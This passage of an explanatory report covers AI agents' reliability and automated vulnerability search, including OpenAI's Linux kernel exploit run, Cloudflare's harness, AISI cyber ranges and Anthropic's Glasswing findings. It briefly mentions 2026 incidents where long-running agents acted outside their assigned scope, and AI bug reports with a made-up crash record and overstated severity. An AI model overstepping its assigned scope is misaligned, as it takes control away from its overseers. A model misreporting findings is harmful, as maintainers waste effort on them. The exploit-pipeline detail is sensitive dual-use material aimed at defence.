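| 20% | 1.2 hours | 4.1 hours | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |

The horizons in the lower rows apply only to requests that can be completed. Assuming one request in five is impossible, the 80% horizon more than doubles between March and October, whereas the uncorrected horizon hardly changes. Without the correction, even the most capable agent could not have an 80% horizon of any useful length, because it would always fail the one request in five that is impossible.

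But the correction can go too far, because a good colleague asks what an unclear request means, and an agent that guesses wrong has failed at part of the job. A manager deciding what to delegate should care about the uncorrected figure, while someone comparing the agent's skill with METR's benchmark needs the corrected one. Naam's allowance is meant to make this correction for OpenAI, and he says that uncertainty about its size hardly affects his conclusions.

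**Hard-task selection** is more difficult to correct for. A ten-minute job is often quicker to do than to explain, so the short tasks that people give to agents may be unusually awkward. This would make agents look worse on short tasks than they would on a random sample. But researchers presumably also delegate few tasks that they expect agents to fail. To measure the net effect, a company would have to give agents a random sample of all its tasks, including those people normally do themselves.

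**Expert timing** may matter most. METR times people who are new to the project, and specialists may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, a task it puts at 16 minutes could take up to 160 minutes on METR's scale. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to about 3.3-fold, and Google's 41-fold gap to about 4.1-fold. Ten is the upper end of the range, so a realistic correction would leave wider gaps.

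The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also uncertain. Thirty-three times the OpenAI figure of 16 minutes is nearly nine hours, but that is an extrapolation. The highest 80% horizon he gives from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure. Newer models would presumably score higher, but METR hasn't confirmed by how much.

Naam is probably right that agents are much less reliable at everyday work than a casual reader of METR's chart would think. His 33-fold figure is harder to defend as a measure of how much the benchmark overstates their ability. A large part of it could come from a difference in how people were timed, and an unknown part from people's choice of tasks to give agents.

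### Assistance and autonomy

An agent that fails at half its tasks can still be very useful if someone notices the failures. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But people remain closely involved, and TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

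METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI's effect on Anthropic as a whole and published its report on 5 November 2026. Its main estimate, as reported by The Indian Express, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on an internal index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the acceleration as of October 2026. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, METR says that staff described AI as speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not by making fully autonomous contributions. It also saw "some signs" that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

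Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. That seems hard to square with progress that is only twice as fast, but the two can be consistent. If AI makes a share *a* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall gain is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a / 12)

This equals 2 when *a* is about 55%, so a 12-fold gain on slightly more than half of the work would double the overall pace, because the remaining work would take up most of the time. A simpler explanation is that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and wording, and partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

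Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic gave METR internal data and access to staff, but removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details would be commercially damaging and could help others speed up too. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

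Close supervision also matters for safety, because in several incidents in 2026 long-running agents acted outside the scope their developers had assigned.

At OpenAI, most of the important ideas still come from people. Staff who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

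## How automated vulnerability search works and how it scores in tests

Vulnerability search is close to the best case for a large system of agents because it depends less on a single good idea than a research project does. METR's speedrun agents stalled once they ran out of ideas, but an agent that finds no vulnerabilities in one part of a large program can move on to the next.

### Why the task suits agents

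A program like the Linux kernel consists of many thousands of functions, and a reviewer can often find a flaw in one of them without understanding the rest. Few organisations would pay people to review every function, because most reviews find nothing, but an hour of an agent's work costs much less than an hour of a person's.

A mistake in one investigation also tends not to affect the others. Suppose an agent investigates 5,000 places in the code separately and handles each correctly 99% of the time. About 50 investigations would go wrong, and the other 4,950 would be unaffected. If these were instead 5,000 dependent steps in one task, the chance of finishing without an error would be practically zero.

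The third advantage is that an agent can often test a suspected vulnerability by running the program. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) defines a reportable finding as a root cause, an impact, a condition that connects the two, and evidence that the condition holds. Suppose the sports club's program never checks who is asking for a member's record. The missing check is the root cause, and the impact is that any member can read another's payments. The condition is that an ordinary account can retrieve someone else's record, and the evidence is the log of a test in which it did. A crash alone doesn't meet this definition, since many crashes are of no use to an attacker.

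DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked entrants in its AI Cyber Challenge to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities automatically. The competition ended in 2025. *Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security* (2024) tested models on one part of that work, producing an input that triggers a flaw. A sanitizer, a tool that monitors a running program for faults, detected whether the input had worked. If it hadn't, the model analysed the failed attempt and tried again. A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* described a tool that searched for flaws as well as trying to trigger them in an isolated environment, and attached a repair for a person to review.

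### What running the program can't settle

Some flaws are in the design. If the club's program let anyone reset a password with the member's date of birth, it would do exactly what its author intended, and no test would fail. To recognise the flaw, an agent has to know what the software should allow, which often isn't written down. Agents do find some flaws like this, and OpenAI says Aardvark uncovered logic errors in testing. But whether such behaviour counts as a flaw depends on how someone interprets the program's purpose.

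Severity is also hard to check by running code. The 948 flaws in OpenAI's Linux run all lead to full control of the machine. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) points out that they only help someone who already has a limited account on the machine, and don't by themselves let anyone in from the internet. Such a flaw could expose every customer on a shared server, but it matters less on a laptop with one user, where whoever controls that user's account can already read most of the important data.

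A demonstration in a virtual machine shows that a flaw can be exploited in that configuration, but other installations may have the faulty code switched off or another barrier in front of it. OpenAI used an ordinary desktop system with its standard protections on, so the demonstrations didn't depend on a weakened target, but they still can't show how many real phones and servers are exposed.

*ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 cases from real software, gives an agent an input that triggers a known flaw and tests whether the agent can turn it into a working exploit. The researchers vary the protections on each case so they can measure how much difference a protection makes. Benchmarks of this type can't show whether a given company has the protection switched on.

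### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI published its account of the October run, *A thousand fewer paths to root*, on 4 November 2026. It calls the agents that choose the code "scouts" and those that look for flaws in it "analysts". The scouts selected 5,034 targets, totalling some 2.8 million lines, or about 7% of the kernel, according to ENTER.CO's Spanish-language report on the run, *OpenAI*. The table divides the total cost of $1,213,430 by the number of items left after each stage.

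| After this stage | Number | Total cost divided by number |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to inspect | 5,034 targets | $241 |
| Finding candidate flaws (12 hours) | 2,308 candidates | $526 |
| Reproducing them (30 hours) | 1,724 reproduced flaws | $704 |
| Building and grouping exploits | 948 distinct flaws that give root access | $1,280 |

The agents failed to reproduce 584 candidates. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, only 3% of these failures came from a wrong analysis by the model, which would be about 18. A flaw can be real even if nobody can trigger it in a virtual machine, for example because the code controls a device the machine lacks. But the 3% is OpenAI's own judgement, and a flaw nobody has triggered is hard to confirm.

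A reproduced flaw isn't necessarily useful to an attacker. Besides the 948 root flaws, the agents built 291 demonstrations that leak information. That leaves 485 of the 1,724 reproduced flaws with no demonstrated gain for an attacker, or more if the two groups overlap. Some of these may be harmless, and others may be dangerous in ways the agents didn't find or didn't try, since they worked only on the most promising flaws.

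Testing whether an exploit reaches root is easy, but the 20 misattributed exploits in the early run of 200 would all pass. Help Net Security reports that after human reviewers found them, OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses its assigned flaw. Without such a check, the same 10% error rate would have matched about 95 of the 948 flaws with exploits that don't use them. One way to check is to repair only the assigned flaw and run the exploit again, because an exploit that still works must be using something else.

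OpenAI gave the model the relevant source code and told it to write patches in the style of the nearby code, run checks on them and look for variants of the same flaw. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* reports that the company believes such patches can be correct and robust "with human expert-guided iteration". Human guidance matters because reviewers found that some early patches missed variants or risked slowing the kernel. Security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before OpenAI sends them to the maintainers.

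OpenAI's patches for the 948 flaws are proposals, and the maintainers decide what to do with them, so it is an overstatement to report, as some headlines do, that OpenAI "patched" the flaws. After ten days, 61 of the flaws were already patched, 299 were under public discussion, and another 43 had a repair in preparation. According to Infobae, the maintainers had made this progress on their own. If these groups don't overlap, other people already knew about 403 of the flaws (43%), which is good independent evidence that many of the findings were real. In that case, at most 545 were still unknown to everyone else by the end of the ten days.

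### What the price includes

OpenAI compares the cost with what security contests have paid for a single Linux exploit of this kind. At Pwn2Own's price of $20,000 each, 948 exploits would be worth about $19 million, and at TyphoonPWN's $70,000, about $66 million. But those prices reflect scarcity, so no contest would buy 948 exploits at that rate, and trying to sell them all would quickly drive the price down.

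A smaller test gives a more realistic comparison. OpenAI ran the system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, Google's reward programme for flaws in a hardened kernel that exposes less code to attack. The agents produced 21 root exploits in 112 hours for $32,936, or $1,568 each. OpenAI estimates that they would earn about $1.5 million if the programme accepted them all. That is roughly $71,000 per exploit, more than the entire test cost. The programme had accepted 26 such exploits from all participants in 2026.

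Each exploit cost only about a fifth more with a hardened kernel than in the main run. But the hardened-kernel run cost less than 3% as much in total, so the comparison doesn't support a firm conclusion. The smaller run may have stopped while the easier flaws were still being found.

The quoted costs cover only the model calls. If a researcher needed two hours to review each of the 948 flaws, the review would take 1,896 hours, close to a working year. At $150 an hour, the rate METR used for its speedrun, this would add about $284,000, or 23%, to the quoted costs. OpenAI expects better tools to make the process cheaper, so it describes its figures as an upper limit.

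The price per flaw has already fallen. In July, the same kind of search with GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 root flaws for $513,690, according to ENTER.CO, or about $3,100 each. The October run found 5.7 times as many for 2.4 times the money, even though developers had spent the three months between the runs hardening the code. OpenAI credits stronger models, but the larger budget must also have helped, and any improvements to the harness between the runs would account for part of the difference.

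The comparison also shows that a search reveals little about what it missed. Most of the flaws found in October were probably already in the kernel in July, so the July run must have missed the great majority of them, and nobody knows how many flaws the October run missed.

### One long task or thousands of short ones?

By METR's standard, OpenAI's search was a short task done thousands of times. The search took 12 hours, so no agent in that stage could have worked for longer than that, and most probably worked for far less. The total work may still have been more than a person does in a year. If an analyst agent spent half an hour on each of the 5,034 targets, the total would be about 2,500 hours, which about 210 agents working in parallel could finish in 12 hours.

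Finding each flaw depends on its own chain of steps, but the whole run also depends on which parts of the kernel the scouts choose. No analyst looked at the 93% they left out, so the later stages will miss any dangerous flaw there, however careful they are.

The long-lasting part of such a system is its record of which targets agents have already searched, which suspected flaws they have ruled out and which reports describe the same flaw. OpenAI's run needed this record for several days, but a company that continuously searches all its software needs it for as long as the service runs.

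### Keeping track of the search

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company built such a record. The company began with about 450 lines of instructions for a coding agent, which audited one code repository (the folder holding a program's code and history) in a single session. Three agents first mapped the program. Hunters each looked for one class of attack, and validators tried to disprove their findings. A fresh agent checked the surviving findings against the code again before the system submitted them.

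A single run with these instructions found real flaws, but only about half as many as several runs combined, and mostly the simpler ones. If every flaw had a 50% chance of turning up in each run, five runs would find 97% of them. But if half the flaws were easy to find, with a 90% chance per run, and half were hard, with a 10% chance, one run would still find 50%, while five runs would find only 70% and ten runs 83%. Cloudflare's total excludes flaws that no run found, so the true share for a single run is lower than half.

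The single session also had limits that a better prompt couldn't remove. The context window filled up after about an hour, and compaction then dropped the record of some flaws the agent had found earlier. A crash or a refused connection meant starting again. And an agent working in one repository couldn't see how other programs used that repository's code, although many flaws appear where two programs interact.

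Cloudflare solved this by giving each phase its own agent and having a program assign the work. The model starts each job afresh, so everything that has to last is stored in a database. If an agent crashes, the harness can restart that one job and keep the rest. Hunters can also start more hunters, which handle between 9% and 20% of all tasks, depending on the model. Cloudflare took about six weeks to get from the first session to a system that covered 128 repositories.

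Deduplication comes after the search. In OpenAI's run, the agents wrote 221 more exploits than there were distinct flaws. Reports with different titles and line numbers can describe the same flaw, so comparing the text isn't enough. A better test is whether one repair stops both exploits. Cloudflare advises small teams not to add a separate deduplication agent until duplicates become a real burden.

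Cloudflare validates findings with a different model from the one that searched. It had noticed that different models find different flaws in the same code, and it expects them to make different mistakes as well. Ordinary code first checks that the file and lines cited in a report exist, and then an agent tries to disprove the claim. In the minimal version that Cloudflare recommends, the validator can't file findings of its own.

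As with voting, the gain from adding a second validator depends on the two making independent mistakes. Suppose a search produces 700 real findings and 300 false ones, and a validator passes 95% of the real ones and 30% of the false ones. That leaves 665 real and 90 false. A second validator with the same pass rates but independent mistakes would reduce the false findings to 27, but it would also wrongly reject 33 real ones, leaving 632.

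The programmer evilsocket built *audit* by recreating an earlier version of Cloudflare's design from its public description. The tool has eight stages and uses many narrow agents that are meant to disagree. One stage checks only whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, which running the code in isolation doesn't show.

### Reports on code that has already been repaired

The agents in OpenAI's run seem to have raised few false alarms, but controlled tests are less reassuring. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested nine agents on 265 pairs of code changes. In each pair, one change contained a known flaw and the other had that flaw repaired. The table shows six of the agents.

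| Agent | Findings per scan, flawed version | Findings per scan, repaired version | Repaired versions with at least one finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 85.3% |
| GPT-6 sol | 3.1 | 2.7 | 82.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 1.7 | 1.2 | 59.6% |
| Codex Security | 1.2 | 0.9 | 54.3% |

No agent reported the known flaw in the repaired version, so they could tell the flawed and repaired versions apart. But they reported nearly the same number of findings on both. A programmer who sees two findings from Claude Opus 5.5 therefore learns little about whether the change is dangerous. Some findings on repaired code may be other, real flaws, so these counts aren't false-alarm rates, and someone still has to read each finding.

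Codex Security and the plain reviewer both used GPT-5.6 sol, so comparing them tests the harness. The plain reviewer found 31 flaws that Codex Security missed, and Codex Security found 9 that the plain reviewer missed. On 21 of those 31, Codex Security reported nothing. It also cost $3.74 per scan, about five times as much as the plain reviewer. The test rules may have hurt its results, because they switched off delegation to other agents and forbade the long builds and tests that a security tool needs to confirm a suspected flaw by running the code.

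Older tools did even worse than AI agents in at least one comparison. Static analysis tools search code for patterns that people have written as rules. On the combined score used in *AgenticVulHunter* (2026), CodeQL scored 0.6%, Semgrep 3.7% and Snyk 0.9%. An agent that looks up security knowledge as it needs it scored 18.4% with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model, and 23.8% with the larger DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus. A rival design that used the same Qwen model and drew on about 38,600 lines of general security knowledge scored 11.8%. These are the developers' own measurements, and even their best result is low.

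### A written method that improves itself

Wang and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn a better method of searching while the model and the harness stayed the same. Their system, EVOHUNT, stores the method in a text file called a playbook, which starts empty and grows in a loop:

1. An audit agent searches a batch of programs with the current playbook.
2. An evaluator compares its findings with the known flaws and writes a report on what went wrong.
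3. A reviser turns these failures into general advice, without the names of particular programs.
4. The system runs the old and new playbooks on the same batch and keeps the better one. Each batch can include earlier cases, so that a new rule doesn't undo an old lesson.

The researchers used 813 public security advisories from 2023 to 2025 to develop the playbooks, which grew to 1,616 and 2,177 lines. They then tested them on 371 advisories from January to April 2026. They chose only severe flaws that an attacker with few or no privileges could exploit easily and that a program could reproduce on an isolated machine. This selection makes scoring more objective, but it leaves out many of the flaws that are hardest to judge.

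GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness produced working exploits for 4 of the 371 flaws with an empty playbook and for 23 with an evolved one. The open model GLM-5.1, with its own playbook, identified about 42 flaws (11.3%), compared with about 34 (9.2%) for Codex Security. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the difference in working exploits, 31 to 13, is much harder to explain that way.

Codex Security runs on a different model and harness, so neither result shows that the playbook alone beats a commercial product. Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security* lists further limits. Each playbook grew only once, so luck may have affected the results, and an AI model scored the findings. OpenAI also updated Codex Security a week after the paper appeared, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), so the comparison is with an older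 version. GLM-5.1's training data run to January 2026, so the model could have seen the earliest test cases.

The comparison between an empty and an evolved playbook is more convincing, because everything else stays the same. The playbook that GLM-5.1 had developed also helped weaker models, raising Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 2.4% to 6.5% and that of a second small Qwen model from 1.1% to 4.6%. Developing the playbooks cost about $1,400 in subscriptions.

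The playbook written by GPT-5.4 lets the agent report a flaw only with a reproduced exploit, and a sample of the resulting findings contained no false alarms. GLM-5.1's playbook contains more than thirty instructions to keep looking and allows weaker evidence. The agent using it found more flaws but left more findings for people to sort.

The success rates of around 10% on EVOHUNT's test and OpenAI's count of 948 flaws in Linux measure different things. An EVOHUNT agent scores only if it finds one particular flaw, and any others it finds in the same program don't count. OpenAI counted every flaw its agents could demonstrate and had no list of flaws they should have found, so the Linux result can't be turned into a success rate. An agent that scores low on EVOHUNT's test can still find flaws in a search. Wang and colleagues' system has itself produced 28 confirmed discoveries in 18 projects.

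### Attacks on a simulated network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, also measures whether agents can go beyond finding a flaw in source code and carry out a whole attack. It does this on cyber ranges, which are closed, simulated computer networks. The best known, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, each of which may take an agent many cycles of its loop. These steps depend on each other, unlike the places in a codebase where an agent looks for flaws, so the range tests sustained work much more directly than the Linux run does.

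AISI built it because good results on isolated exercises no longer showed much about a model's ability to carry out whole attacks. Its 95 narrow tasks cover skills such as analysing programs without their source code. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives pass rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

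In results from May 2026, AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed this range before.

If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, 6 successes in 10 would imply a success rate of about 98.4% per step, and 3 in 10 about 96.3%. A difference of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the success rate for the whole attack. With only ten attempts, though, the true rate behind 6 out of 10 could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the results don't clearly show that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5. They also predate GPT-6 Astra.

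AISI estimates time horizons for security tasks, much as METR does for software. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time for the 80% horizon was 4.7 months, counted from late 2024. At the first rate, the horizon grows about 2.8-fold a year, and at the second about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI calculates that METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

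AISI's February estimate limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. The average attempt in SWE-Marathon used more than ten times as many, so agents given a typical token budget for long tasks might complete longer tasks than AISI's time horizons suggest. However, a fixed limit makes it easier to compare models released at different times.

### Live defenders and unfamiliar code

AISI's ranges have no defenders, and AISI notes that they also lack defensive software and don't penalize an agent for setting off an alarm. The agent starts with access to the network and can retry a failed step as often as its budget allows.

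When defenders are watching, an agent's actions can expose it. Suppose an agent needs 200 actions that a defender could notice, each with a 0.5% chance of exposing it, and that discovery ends the attack. The agent would stay hidden through all 200 only 37% of the time, so a 60% success rate on the undefended range would fall to about 22%. An agent could act more cautiously, but the ranges don't show whether current models can do that.

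Defenders can do little to hinder a search like OpenAI's, because the agents work on a copy of the code in their own virtual machines, where defenders cannot see failed attempts. How well the software's users are protected depends on how soon a repair reaches their machines. OpenAI warns that anyone with a limited account on an out-of-date system and enough resources should be treated as having full control of it.

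Unfamiliarity with the code might matter more. Linux is among the most discussed programs in the world, and models' training data probably includes much of its code and decades of arguments about its flaws. EVOHUNT's test flaws became public only in 2026, but they are in open-source programs whose code may well have been in the training data too. Models would have had no such exposure to a bank's internal payment system. An agent may have to work out how to build the system, which rules the system should enforce and what normal behaviour looks like before it can recognise a flaw.

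Cloudflare's experience suggests that agents can cope with at least some of these difficulties. The company uses the same harness, without language-specific adjustments, to search code written in several languages, including Rust, Go, C and Lua. But nobody has a complete list of the flaws in Cloudflare's code, so its experience doesn't show whether the agents miss a larger share of flaws there than in well-known software. A fairer test would be to add the same kinds of known flaw to public and private programs of similar size, then compare how many the agents find in each group.

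## What vulnerability-finding agents have found in public software

Searches of public software produce four counts that are easy to confuse. A candidate is a possible flaw that a model has flagged. A confirmed flaw is one that a person or a working demonstration has shown to be real, and a patched flaw is one that the maintainers have repaired. The number of CVEs depends partly on maintainers' habits, because some repair a flaw without publishing an entry.

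How much of the work is automated also varies. In 2025, Sean Heelan chose the code himself and read every answer. By late 2026, Anthropic's models were searching hundreds of projects and sending maintainers some reports that no person had checked.

### The first finds

Google's Big Sleep agent found its first zero-day in real software in late 2024, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (January 2026) reports that a forecasting project later credited Big Sleep and AISLE, a start-up, with dozens of critical vulnerabilities in Linux, curl, OpenSSL and SQLite during 2025. That figure doesn't separate Google's finds from AISLE's.

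Heelan's find with o3 involved no agent, but he described it in much more detail. He had already found one flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and he used it to test the model. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code that contained the flaw, told it what type of flaw to look for, and asked 100 times. It found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and raised a false alarm in 28. (These figures add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off.)

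Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, and it found the same flaw in 1 of 100 runs. At 8% per run, someone would need nine runs for a better than even chance of finding the flaw, and at 1% they would need 69.

Another report from the larger test described a flaw that Heelan hadn't known about, now listed as CVE-2025-37899. If two connections share a session and one logs off, the kernel can free memory that the other is still using. Heelan puts the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50, so the find depended on an expert willing to read through the noise. From the report, Heelan also learned that the fix he had proposed for the first flaw was inadequate.

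### Twelve flaws in OpenSSL

AISLE automated most of what Heelan had done by hand. Its system scans the code, sorts the possible vulnerabilities, builds an exploit where that is useful and possible, and then writes and tests a patch. People choose the target and supervise the system. For high-profile projects, they also review the reports and fixes.

On 27 January 2026, the maintainers of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, published 12 new vulnerabilities, all of which AISLE had reported. They rated one high severity, one moderate and ten low. Three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000. All 12 received a CVE and a fix, and for five the maintainers accepted a patch that AISLE's system had proposed.

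The maintainers' judgement makes this stronger evidence than a company's own count. OpenSSL's chief technology officer credited AISLE with all 12 flaws and praised the quality of its reports. But "12 of 12" is AISLE's share of the flaws in one release, and AISLE doesn't say how many of its reports OpenSSL rejected, so the false-positive rate is unknown. AISLE says it also sent more than 30 additional reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and that most were valid.

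OpenSSL's code may also have been an unusually good place to look for flaws, which would explain some of AISLE's result. A reader who replied to AISLE's post passed on a claim that none of the 12 flaws affected BoringSSL, Google's own version of the library.

### From one program to a thousand

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software. TechInformed reported at the time that Anthropic was still sorting the findings and disclosing them to maintainers, so the figure does not show how many the maintainers accepted or repaired. The research was done by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which had about 15 members according to Fortune (2026). Even a small team can start a search of many programs, but it would need a long time to check 500 results.

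Nicholas Carlini found the 23-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel by having an agent search the source code file by file. This method doesn't require anyone to guess where the flaws are. The agent examines dull, rarely read files as closely as the ones researchers like to study, but many of its searches find nothing.

Project Glasswing extended this approach to much of the software the internet depends on. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 and gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The partners searched their own software, and Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects.

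After a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most details are not public. The clearest result comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's model. Elektroniktidningen's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl* lists 180 of these as serious, 80 as moderate and 11 as mild. Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

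The open-source search is easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard. The dashboard's totals cover findings by all Claude models from November 2025 to 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
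| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The findings have also received 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices on the site where many projects keep their code. One finding can have both a CVE and an advisory.

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. That rate may not apply to the other 31,590 candidates, because the reviewed findings aren't a random sample. Anthropic gives priority to those that look most severe. The rate also doesn't apply directly to the reports that maintainers receive, since the firms didn't review 63% of them.

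Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported findings. Many reports were recent, and projects usually have 90 days before a finder publishes the details. Some maintainers may also have decided that a fix wasn't worth the effort.

### Disputed totals

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counts 442 CVEs found by Anthropic, nearly twice the number on Anthropic's dashboard. VulnCheck also searches CVE records and changes to the Linux kernel, so its count probably includes flaws that Anthropic's staff reported outside the programme.

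VulnCheck counts 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard shows 629. The ledger is meant to cover every finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so a difference in scope doesn't obviously explain the gap, and outsiders can't tell which figure is more accurate.

VulnCheck reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but only 15 fixes. By the dashboard's count, however, patches rose by 208 in about two months, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) gave in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* to 629. That is one patch for every 57 new findings. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the 4,458 reported findings that remained, assuming all of them needed a patch and no new ones arrived.

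VulnCheck also found that the number of duplicates in the ledger had risen from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second report of a flaw that Anthropic had already found itself, so the increase mainly shows that Anthropic had counted many of its own flaws more than once. VulnCheck instead takes it as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. When Anthropic removed the duplicates in November, three of its totals fell below October's.

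Better evidence for VulnCheck's concern about delay is that, by September, the ledger listed 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

### Bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

The dashboard's rate of valid findings depends on the security firms' judgement, and maintainers may disagree. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if the maintainer won't fix it, for example because nobody could normally reach the faulty code.

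The curl project provides a detailed comparison. In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, the reports go to maintainers "without human review or triage". On 5 November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, who leads the project, gives its initial verdict:

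| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Therefore, 91% of the service's findings identified a problem in the code, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Anthropic's 94.2% comes from different findings and different judges, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they show that maintainers can receive mostly "valid" findings and still learn of few security flaws.

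Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability also depends on the project's standards. Stenberg says that curl had recently begun to treat far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, including some it would once have called low-severity vulnerabilities. He thinks the reports are of high quality but that the model labels bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The incorrect report was the most dangerous because its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

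Claude's severity ratings are also too high. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Some of this gap would appear even if Claude were as likely to underrate a flaw as to overrate it, because Anthropic sends the findings that look most severe to reviewers first, so overrated flaws tend to be reviewed before underrated ones. A maintainer who knows how people use the software can correct both kinds of error, but only after reading the report.

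### Ten months in service at Mandiant

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, has used an agent system called AVDH for ten months. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that the system has searched tens of millions of lines of code and produced tens of thousands of findings. Twelve have received a CVE, and about a dozen more are going through disclosure.

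Mandiant chooses the code, and one agent maps it and suggests what to skip. A person reviews the map before the search begins. Other agents list the places where outsiders can send data to the program, collect the related safety checks and suggest possible flaws. Several agents then assess each suggestion, with settings that make their reasoning more varied, and another sorts the results into confirmed, disproven and rejected. A consultant then tries to reproduce every confirmed finding, and Mandiant discards any that can't be reproduced.

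Mandiant also searches its clients' private code, where a flaw would not normally receive a CVE, so twelve CVEs from tens of thousands of findings doesn't mean that nearly all the findings were false. In one investigation of stolen company code, the system found more than 100 high-severity flaws in two days, and people verified them. But Help Net Security doesn't report how many findings the consultants discarded over the ten months, which would show how well the agents check each other.

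The ten months, like Codex Security's 30 days of testing, measure how long the service has run, not how long any one agent stayed on task. They also show that Mandiant found the system useful enough to keep.

### How maintainers experienced it

Poor AI-generated reports arrived well before good ones. In 2025, about 20% of the submissions to curl's bounty programme, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities, were worthless AI-generated text, and only about 5% described a genuine vulnerability. Someone still had to read the worthless reports before rejecting them. One, shown in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), named a function that didn't exist and included a made-up record of a crash.

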